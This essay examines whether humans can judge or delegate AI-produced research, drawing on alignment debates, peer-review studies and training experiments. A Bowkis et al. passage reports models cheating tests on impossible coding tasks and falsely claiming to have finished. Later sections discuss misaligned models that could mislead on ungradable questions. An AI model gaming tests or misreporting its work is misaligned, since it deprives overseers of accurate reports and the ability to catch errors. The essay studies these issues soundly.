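The engineer, who is the supervisor in the earlier drinking water example, can use the test to compare the new treatment with the old one, and her laboratory's staff know how often such tests mislead. She can do this only because the model supplied a statement of the problem along with the solution. Once she has read that statement, she can pose the task herself.

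A computer could partly help the person with the nine-year-old's mind. Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, could confirm that the proof is valid, and he could read the result. He would then know that some statement has a proof, but not what the statement means or why anyone wanted it proved.

The table treats each ability as something a supervisor has or lacks, but both abilities come in degrees. With enough money, the hospital could hire specialists to attack its system for a year, and it would miss fewer security holes.

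### Whether judging is easier than producing

Leike thinks evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, and he proposed this as a general principle in his talk. He cited the belief that NP contains problems no fast program can solve, and gave everyday examples. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in. Shoppers can tell which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. A programmer who is shown the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug can confirm it much more easily than she could have found it.

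In each of these examples, something makes success recognizable. A sport has rules, set in advance, that define winning. The bug report provides evidence that can be checked. The smartphone is a more doubtful case, because a shopper can judge the screen and camera in the shop but not whether the phone will leak her data two years later. The phone she prefers may not be the one she would want if she knew more.

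Leike himself named exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than deciding whether a scribble is your signature. Someone in the audience noted that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. Leike also wondered whether anybody has a good way to tell which economic policies are good.

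Leike wanted above all to apply the principle to research, including the alignment research he hoped AI would eventually do. An assistant that points out flaws would let people approve research that has no flaws they could confirm when shown. But there is again no short certificate that such flaws are absent. If the assistant reports no flaws, the work may be sound or the assistant may have missed something. Leike called knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem. The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more pessimistic and argues that a person who does not know what to ask cannot delegate.

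Even when checking a solution is easier than finding one, it may still be more work than the supervisor can manage. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, the mathematical framework under much of particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do, and that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Checking the proof is surely easier for those five people than finding it would have been, but it may still take them a very long time.

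### Research by the way people evaluate it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, doubts that all research is equally easy to judge, and he sorts it by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a precise measure improved, such as a model's error in predicting text. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because mathematicians have strong methods for checking proofs. In "conceptual research", which includes philosophy and forecasting the distant future, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. He considers humanity's record of judging such work fairly weak, though he notes that philosophers often agree on which papers are good while disagreeing about the answers.

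A single project can fall into all of these categories. When the AI agents of Wen and colleagues beat the researchers' own methods, anyone could see the improvement in the score. Testing whether the agents' methods work on other models and datasets takes further experiments, which is normal science. For now, it is a conceptual question whether we can learn much about people supervising a superhuman model from success with a weak model as supervisor.

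A question can also move from one category to another. Carlsmith counts research as conceptual if nobody can test it before someone has to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity took great conceptual insight, but it is not conceptual research by this definition, because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. A proposal for an experiment is conceptual until somebody runs the experiment.

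Carlsmith also separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A physicist can check a string theory textbook for accuracy by reading it, while anyone else can look into the professors who wrote it and how other experts reviewed it. Most real judgments mix the two. In his example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent, which is evidence from the output. But the detective also assumes that Bob could not have invented so much consistent detail, and that is a judgment about the process. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

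The detective may rarely believe a false alibi from an ordinary suspect and still believe every false alibi from a much cleverer one. A reviewer's record with human authors is therefore weak evidence of how she will do with a model that has learned to satisfy reviewers. The sum-check protocol avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for any prover. Most research has no such guarantee, and Carlsmith expects supervisors to rely more on evidence about how the work was done as outputs become harder to judge.

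He is still fairly hopeful about automating research at the level of the best human experts. He expects experimental work to be automated first, and suggests using it to improve how the rest is evaluated. For instance, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce them with the model's help. This would be a good test of recognition, but the experimenters would know in advance which results to look for.

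### How well experts judge research ideas

The Stanford study *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) measured how well experts judge proposals that nobody has yet tried. Forty-nine specialists in language technology each wrote one research idea about new ways of prompting language models, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. To hide who had written what, the researchers used a language model to put every proposal into the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones did no better than chance. Then 79 expert reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10.

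The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, with an average of 5.64 against 4.84. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones, were not significantly different. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) but hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

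The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. The researchers repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two groups and tested whether one group's scores could predict which ideas the other would place in the top or bottom quarter. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66.0% of the time at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR in 2024. The best AI judge matched the human reviewers 53.3% of the time. At least some of these judges must have a high error rate, because two groups that agree so rarely cannot both be accurate.

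Low agreement does not show which judgments were wrong, so somebody had to carry out the ideas to find out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing whether each idea came from a person or a model.

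| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, the difference was not significant when the researchers compared idea by idea. In most cases, an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly related to its score afterward.

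The written reviews help explain the drop. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see that it had not beaten a simple alternative, or that it cost too much to run. Some AI proposals also included expensive studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Removing the six affected projects did not change the result.

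Before anyone ran an experiment, experts rated the AI ideas more highly than the results would justify. The later scores are still opinions, but they rest on much more evidence. The model dates from 2024, and a newer one may well produce better ideas. The reviewers' difficulty is likely to last longer, because it comes from judging untested proposals.

### When the people who asked the question do the judging

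Unlike the Stanford reviewers, the judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had spent months on the questions they were judging. The study gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, and researchers who had written the original paper graded the result. One paper dealt with the personas that language models adopt. The other sought a way to detect when the data given to a particular kind of model no longer resemble its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus money for experiments. Because the papers were not public, the agents could not look up the answers.

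The authors rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the literature reviews were good and the agents' early hypotheses similar to their own. They objected to how the agents had tested those hypotheses, often on small or artificial datasets, and to the agents' conclusions. In the second project, the agent tried several warning signals, found that none worked and argued that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A working detector would have been enough to prove that one exists, but a handful of failures cannot prove that none does, because that claim covers every signal anyone might try.

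These judges had posed the question and worked on it for months, so they were about as well placed as anyone to recognize an answer. They also had their own preferred methods and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both sources of bias and the tiny sample, but argue that the papers were bad enough for the verdicts to stand. Because both papers were bad, the experiment could test whether the judges would accept wrong work, but not whether they would reject correct work, such as an answer that used an approach they had never considered.

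The same gap limits what we can conclude about AI reviewers. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points that the human experts later raised. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it was judging well or rejecting everything. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight.

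Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because ordinary peer review is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organizers had repeated the process. Their own method is more careful, but it takes an expert days per paper, so it could not supply the thousands of judgments needed to train a model.

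### Mathematics with and without formal proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Only some of the results came with proofs in Lean, so the release is useful for comparing checking by machine with checking by experts.

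Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The computer's check will almost never pass an invalid proof of those results, but readers have to work through the arguments for the rest. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one of them and affected two related papers. Lean would reject a faithful translation of an argument with such an error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

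These are only the 17 manuscripts in which somebody has found problems, so the true number may be higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without Lean versions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI should also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. In Carlsmith's terms, this would help people judge the process. If the failures include many convincing proofs that turned out to be wrong, readers should trust an unchecked manuscript less.

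Epoch AI, the research organization behind FrontierMath Erdős, describes formalizing a major result in Lean as essentially a separate project, which may take enormous effort. A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion, with a Lean proof attached. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. If the Lean version is correct, mathematicians who rely on it have good reason to believe the theorem, but no assurance that the argument in the paper is sound.

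A formal proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. They had to know the literature to discover this. Readers of the October manuscripts have also had trouble with the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of them as AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof could show him that the result is true, but it wouldn't make the paper any clearer.

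It is also unclear who thought of all the questions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI did not publish its prompts. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of some of the problems, which were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. They suggested that the model had written those problems itself, and Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If they are right, OpenAI's staff were in a similar position to the engineer with the water test. They could confirm an answer to a question they had not thought to ask, but they would still need a specialist to tell them whether the question was worth asking.

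## Whether someone who does not know what to ask can delegate

John Wentworth doubts that people can count on getting useful results from problems they had not thought to set, as OpenAI's staff may have done. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), a LessWrong post, he argues that people who hand alignment research to an AI will mostly fail because they understand too little about the subject to be good clients.

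He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. On a flat sheet, at most two lines can be perpendicular to each other, because any third line at right angles to the first runs parallel to the second. Without noticing, the client has given an instruction that describes no outcome, like one of the supervisor's 16 instructions in the drinking water example.

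Wentworth's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The client does not know what she needs, what to ask for, or what is possible.
2. She needs some expertise of her own to tell experts from impostors.
3. If she cannot see that the work has failed, she cannot correct it by trying again.
4. So her own understanding is the main limit on what she can delegate.

Wentworth thinks people who delegate alignment research will be unable to pose the task, because they do not know what to ask, and unable to recognize a solution, so they may be taken in by an impostor or miss a failure. He also thinks that most plans for automating the research address neither problem. They try to make the AI a better or more honest expert, but even a brilliant and honest expert cannot draw the seven lines the client asked for. Such plans include training the AI with human feedback to produce alignment research and having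 several copies of it work together.

### When the client does not know what to ask

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, objected in the comments on Wentworth's post that the sketch is a parody and that non-experts work productively with experts all the time. He has a point, since a patient with a stomach ache may not know which questions matter, but her doctor asks them for her.

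Wentworth did not respond to this point directly, but he told another commenter that he thinks medicine works because doctors provide a fairly standardized service and can tell to some extent when other doctors are getting it wrong, even though placebos easily fool patients. On this view, the patient does not need to know what to ask because the profession has already worked that out. Alignment research has no comparable routine. A commenter called aysja made the related point that researchers in a young field struggle to specify questions for anyone else until they have settled on basic methods, because they do not yet know which questions to ask. Karnofsky's observation therefore holds for established professions but is much weaker where the experts are also unsure what to ask.

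A good expert could at least tell the client that her request makes no sense. AI models do not reliably do this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites figures that developers published about their own models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A programmer who knew the task was impossible would recognize such a claim as false, but the client in the sketch would probably believe it.

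### Telling experts from impostors

Wentworth borrows an example from the programmer and investor Paul Graham. A company whose managers have bad taste cannot make its products beautiful just by hiring a great designer, because the managers cannot tell which designers are great. Awards and previous jobs are poor guides, since they depend heavily on fashion and connections. Someone who trains an AI has a similar problem, because if she cannot tell expert work from a good imitation, she will reward both.

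Wentworth illustrates the mistake with a person who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model is not trying to deceive anyone and that they can trust its answer, even though the model never assessed the plan. Wentworth expects at least 30% of the people who want to delegate alignment research to notice this error, but he expects real errors to be subtler.

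Jonathan Paulson replied that the argument "proves way too much", since most white-collar jobs consist of delegated work. He wrote that it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, made the same objection in a later review of the post. She argued that if understanding a good idea were as hard as inventing it, open debate would not work at all, and a person who had solved alignment could not convince anyone else. Leike makes much the same claim about research in general.

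Wentworth replied to Paulson but not to Kosoy. He thinks that in most successful delegation, the client could have done the work herself, is buying something standardized, or only needs to look competent to other non-experts. Paulson answered that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone and the head of Boeing could not design an airliner. Wentworth then said that a leader needs to be able to do each piece of the work, down to the level of standard parts. He guessed that Steve Jobs could do this at Apple and that Cook cannot. He wrote that Boeing probably has nobody like Jobs, so he expects its planes to be "wildly suboptimal".

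This reply concedes a lot, because a plane that is much worse than it could have been still gets its passengers to Chicago, and most people would say the head of Boeing had delegated successfully. Wentworth had already told Paulson that he was describing what usually goes wrong, and that he expected mediocre results more often than total failure.

Wentworth has a better example in his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid a developer for a simple app to keep track of customers. The app is slow and full of bugs. Simon Fischer, another commenter, pointed out that people can see an app is slow without knowing how to program. Wentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed. But his uncle could not tell a competent developer from a bad one in advance, and could not afford to pay for a whole app each time he wanted to find out. He probably also did not know how much better the app could have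 been.

Fischer joked that Wentworth's argument would prove that P equals NP, which would mean that checking an answer is never fundamentally easier than finding one. He also mentioned interactive proofs. Wentworth answered that complexity theory always starts from a formal specification, so nobody has to ask whether the specification matches what the client wants. Paulson, Kosoy and Fischer give good reasons to think that a client can often judge work she could not have done, but they all assume that she has something definite to judge it against.

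### Failures that nobody sees

People correct most bad work by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing the fault. Wentworth argues that this fails when the client cannot tell that anything has gone wrong.

The commenter DirectedEvolution replied that many failures are obvious to people who don't know how the product works. President Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organization that landed astronauts on the Moon, and he would not have needed to understand rockets to know whether to pay. DirectedEvolution proposed that a non-expert can delegate a project if it is achievable, she can easily verify its overall success, and she can offer a believable reward for a result she has described. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because nobody at the time had a standard method of testing whether a medicine worked.

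Wentworth roughly agreed with this, and DirectedEvolution agreed that no reliable test of alignment exists yet, but they disagreed about what to do in the meantime. DirectedEvolution suggested that people may already be able to judge proposals for such a test. Wentworth asked readers to imagine that the client from the sketch is told she must learn about lines and colours before she can judge the drawing. She decides to hire someone to learn about them for her, and plans to evaluate that person's method of judging the drawing. Wentworth thinks she should learn by drawing some lines on paper herself.

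DirectedEvolution also accepts that the client has to know what to ask, because its conditions require the client to describe the result before anybody can try to earn the reward. Kennedy did not need to know how to reach the Moon, but somebody had to think of going there. According to DirectedEvolution, the client in the sketch fails because they cannot describe the result.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why undetected failures matter more in alignment than in most sciences. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. The mistake harmed nobody before they gave up the idea, after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, a developer may release it before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues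 therefore think that AI researchers have to judge safety well the first time.

### Whether people would do better alone

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, accepted for the sake of argument that people are too ignorant to know what they are looking for or to recognize a good idea. But then, he wrote, their own alignment research is doomed too, so the argument gives no reason to prefer it to research by AI. (He does prefer it, for other reasons.)

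Wentworth replied that people who want to delegate the problem are usually trying to avoid thinking hard about it, so they understand less than those who work on it themselves. Karnofsky said that this did not describe him. He wants people to do alignment research now, partly so that they will be better able to automate it later. He also offered the rule of thumb that if today's researchers could succeed given a lot more time, they would be reasonably likely to succeed with many AI systems of roughly human ability. Wentworth called him a good role model. By then they disagreed only about how many people behave like Karnofsky, and none of the commenters had evidence about that.

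An argument from Bowkis and colleagues answers Byrnes's objection better than Wentworth did. They argue that reviewers will miss more errors in AI research than in human research, even if the AI is not trying to deceive them. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Models also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share the same errors, so ten of their papers that agree may provide little more evidence than one. If this is right, a person can be good enough to do research with her colleagues but not to supervise an AI that does it, and Karnofsky's rule of thumb is too optimistic.

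Wentworth's remedy is for the client to gain expertise. She does not have to become a full expert, because he expects each improvement in her understanding to make her somewhat better at asking questions and noticing failures. A better software interface could also help. He tells a story about a plane, possibly the B-52, whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land because its lever was identical to the flaps lever beside it. Adding a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever solved the problem. But the designer has to know which mistake to prevent, so designing the interface also takes expertise. Wentworth also admits that nobody could practise on models far smarter than people when he wrote, because none existed, and that people's understanding of how to align them will probably stay limited.

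People routinely pay for work they could not do themselves, so delegation does not require the ability to do the work. However, a client can rely on the result only if she, or somebody she has good reason to trust, can say what it should be and would notice if it were missing. Her own expertise is one way to meet that condition, but a profession, a public test or a trustworthy model could also meet it.

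### Training on questions that people can grade

A model might become trustworthy through training on questions that people can grade, if what it learns carries over to questions they cannot. Joshua Clymer proposed a version of this in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (February 2025). "Passing the buck" here means letting AI systems take over safety research from people. His procedure has three main steps:

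1. Start with a model that is not badly misaligned.
2. Train it to improve its beliefs on questions whose answers people can grade.
3. Test it on discoveries that people made after the cutoff date of its training data, so that it cannot have read about them.

If the model does well, its developers have some reason to trust its conclusions on questions that nobody can grade.

Suppose a model's training data end in January 2025, and in June 2025 a laboratory shows that a drug slows a disease. A tester gives the model the evidence available in January and asks how likely the drug is to work. The model first gives a probability of 40%, then 80% after more reasoning. One simple way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 here because the drug works. The model's error falls from $(1-0.4)^2 = 0.36$ to $(1-0.8)^2 = 0.04$, so the extra reasoning improved its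 forecast. Over thousands of such questions, training can favour the ways of reasoning that reduce the error.

The later discovery makes this a better test than asking people whether they find the model's reasoning convincing, because the model has no chance to influence the laboratory experiment, however persuasively it argues. Graders can still be wrong about which results are sound.

The starting condition matters because a badly misaligned model could reason well on every question that people can grade and mislead them on the rest, if it could tell the two apart. Ansh warns that models will probably be able to distinguish the subjects used for testing from the subjects people really care about. Clymer's procedure therefore cannot establish that a model is honest. It tests whether the model's judgment is good enough, on the assumption that developers have already ruled out the worst kinds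 of dishonesty.

In a comment on Wentworth's post two years earlier, Dalcy had suggested a similar test using the history of science. An experimenter would train a model only on text from before Claude Shannon's theory of information, describe the problems that led up to it, and see whether the model arrived at something equivalent. The grader could compare the model's answer with Shannon's, so she would not need to be as good as he was. Dalcy thought this was probably still too difficult in practice. There may not be enough good historical records, choosing and grading the examples would take a lot of expertise, and success on old breakthroughs might not carry over to new ones.

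### The leap of faith

Dalcy's last worry applies to Clymer's proposal too. However many graded questions a model gets right, its developers have to trust it without proof when they first rely on it for a question that nobody can grade. Bowkis and colleagues, who count Clymer's plan among the inspirations for the research programme they criticize, state the problem more formally. They call the work people want done the "true task" and the gradable work used for training the "training proxy". If nobody can evaluate the true task, developers cannot directly measure whether training on the proxy improved the model's performance on it.

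In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two look similar, and a model that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about how models behave. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the model has learned to predict the results of bad tests, and its score will not show this.

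People take smaller leaps of this kind all the time. A hospital lets a new surgeon operate unsupervised for the first time because it has seen how earlier trainees turned out. The best defence of Clymer's approach is that developers could also build up a record, by checking many times whether training on one set of questions helps with another set they can grade. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. Researchers can test a model on projects completed after its cutoff date, and using older models would give them more projects to choose from. They can also have laypeople train or supervise a model on tasks that only a specialist can check, then ask the specialist how well it worked. Each success would shorten the final leap, by an amount that depends on how closely the tests resemble the task that nobody can grade.

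### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Many researchers have run a simple version of this check by training a model on easy problems and testing it on hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions from the same subject as models trained on hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues found that models trained to score answers to easy problems carried over better to hard problems than models trained to write answers, which had mixed results. This suggests that a scorer trained on easy problems could help train a solver on hard ones, which would make use of the gap between checking answers and producing them.

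Later work is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that earlier researchers had relied too much on human ideas of difficulty, such as school grade. They measured it from the results of thousands of language models on six public benchmarks, using a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

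Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the question is one point harder, the chance falls to about 27%. The researchers chose the values that best explained which models had answered which questions correctly. They then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

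Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects, a model trained on the easiest group did well on the neighbouring groups but much worse from about the middle of the scale upward. Across the benchmarks, a large enough gap in difficulty could leave a model performing worse than it did before training. The supervisor's task is harder still because human measures of difficulty mostly matched the models' results poorly. In one set of maths problems, the number of reasoning steps had almost no relation to how hard a question was for models. Problems that seem easy to a supervisor may therefore not be easy for the model.

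Kordi and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. The training method seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes tests of models trained on short problems, such as three-step plans, and then given longer ones, such as five-step plans. Every training method except plain fine-tuning improved performance on the longer problems, and a form of reinforcement learning helped most. This fits Sun and colleagues' earlier result and suggests that Kordi and colleagues' findings are partly due to their use of fine-tuning.

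The same tests also showed that training had almost no benefit, or even did harm, when the researchers presented the same procedure in a different form. Practice on programming problems, for instance, did not carry over to the same procedures in other forms. A two-stage training schedule recovered much of the loss, but its designers have to know which other form to prepare the model for.

Supervisors who can grade only easy problems may also end up with a weaker model if they leave out the harder ones. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model practised on its own answers while a teacher model guided it. Students that practised only on grade-school maths, or only on extremely hard problems, generally did worse than those that practised on a broad mixture.

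Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when the hard problems are less tidy than benchmark problems. In one method, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct. They compared it with methods that use no correct labels, such as looking for judgments that are consistent with one another.

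All the methods did significantly worse once the researchers added realistic complications. In one test, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, which could pull the judgments away from the correct solution. In another, they mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no agreed right answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but many were at least as confident about the politics. One method that used no labels marked every liberal opinion as correct. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

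The political test is the closest of these experiments to the case of the client with the seven lines. She does not know whether her question has an answer, so she needs a model that becomes less confident when there isn't one. The test is artificial, since maths and politics are easy to tell apart, and the researchers did not try fine-tuning. But they could see the methods fail because they had built the dataset and knew which items had answers. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, warns that where nobody has correct answers to compare with, a method's failures may go unnoticed until they cause a catastrophe.

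### Why unstated problems are a different test

Tests that compare easy and hard problems vary the difficulty and keep most other things the same. The hard questions on a benchmark have the same format as the easy ones and the same kind of answer key, so a model that has learned to solve easy maths problems has also learned what counts as solving a hard one. When nobody has stated a problem, somebody has to think of it, decide what would count as an answer and judge whether it is worth the effort. Practice on stated problems of any difficulty does not necessarily teach a model to do those things. Success on harder problems is therefore only weak evidence about unstated ones. This is an inference from how the experiments work, since none of them tried to measure the difference between stated and unstated problems.

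An unstated problem may be easy to solve. If somebody had thought to ask, a phone call would have settled the question about Hart's driveway, and a laboratory test would have settled the one about the drinking water. Training a model to handle harder questions would therefore not have helped Hart. Kordi and colleagues rate a question's difficulty only after many models have tried to answer it, so a question that nobody has written down has no rating.

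Ansh distinguishes carrying a skill over to harder problems from carrying it over to another subject. He doubts that the subjects people can evaluate are generally easier than those they cannot. People may be better at judging cryptography than alignment research simply because they have worked on it for longer. He expects skills to carry over fairly well from cryptography to other parts of computer science, but less well to something like population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. Posing problems may differ from solving them even more than one part of computer science differs from another, though nobody has measured that difference either.

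It would also be hard to collect examples for a direct test, because a problem stops being unstated once an experimenter writes it down. Dalcy's use of history offers a partial way around this. In 1940 nobody had stated Shannon's question in the form he gave it, and now anyone can look it up. An experimenter could give a model only the writing available in 1940 and ask what researchers ought to study next, without mentioning communication or hinting at the answer. Clymer's test and Dalcy's original version both give the model more than that, because the tester chooses what to ask with a particular discovery in mind. If a model came up with Shannon's question without such help, that would be much better evidence than a high score on hard maths. But the experimenter could only use questions that people eventually thought of themselves.

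## Letting the model write the questions

A supervisor who cannot think of the right question could let the model write the questions itself. Since 2025 several groups have trained language models this way, mainly because good training questions are expensive. One role, the proposer, writes a problem. Another, the solver, attempts it, and training adjusts both according to how the attempts went. Often a single model plays both roles under different prompts. (Some researchers call the proposer a challenger or a conjecturer.)

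AlphaZero had already become superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, without human examples, and the rules of the game determined who had won. When a model makes up the question, no such rules determine whether an answer is right. Each method therefore needs some other way to judge answers, and many of its failures come from how it does this.

### One round of proposing and solving

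Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, start from a single prompt, such as a request for a three-digit arithmetic problem. They supply no example problems and no answer key. A round goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes a problem.
2. The solver attempts it several times. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. The training program counts the final answers and treats the most common one as correct. This answer is the pseudo-label.
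4. Each attempt that matches the pseudo-label earns 1, and every other attempt earns 0.
5. The proposer earns 1 if some of the attempts agreed and others did not. It earns 0 if they all agreed, which suggests that the problem was too easy, or if they all differed, which suggests that it was too hard.
6. Training makes the outputs that earned a reward more likely. The solver learns at every step, and the proposer at every fifth.

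Let $y_1, \dots, y_N$ be the answers to a problem $x$, let $y_{\text{maj}}$ be the most common one, and let $m$ be the number of attempts that gave it. If $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ stands for 1 when the condition in the braces holds and for 0 when it fails, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{solver}}(y_i) = \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y_{\text{maj}}\} \qquad R_{\text{proposer}}(x) = \mathbf{1}\{1 < m < N\}$$

Chen and colleagues write the lower limit as $0 < m$, which every problem meets, but in their experiments the proposer gets no reward for a problem on which all the answers differ. They considered having the proposer supply an answer with each problem, but the proposer and solver are the same network, so there is no reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's.

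Ten steps into training, the proposer wrote $673 - 145 + 98 \times 2 \div 7$. The experiments used four attempts per problem, but the arithmetic is clearer with ten. Suppose seven attempts give the correct answer, 556, two give 500 by subtracting the last term, and one gives 528 by omitting it. The seven correct attempts each earn a reward of 1, the other three earn 0, and the proposer earns 1.

Ten steps later, the proposer wrote $384 \div (52 \times 2) + 7^3 - 111$. Chen and colleagues print a solver's wrong answer to this problem. The solver calculated that 384 divided by 104 is about 3.69 but kept only the 3, so it answered 235 instead of roughly 235.69. Suppose that six attempts out of ten make this mistake, three give 235.69, and one gives something else. The six wrong attempts earn 1, the three right ones earn 0, and the proposer again earns 1. After more rounds like this, all ten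 attempts may give 235. The proposer then earns 0, because the formula treats a unanimous answer as a sign that the problem is easy, even when that answer is wrong.

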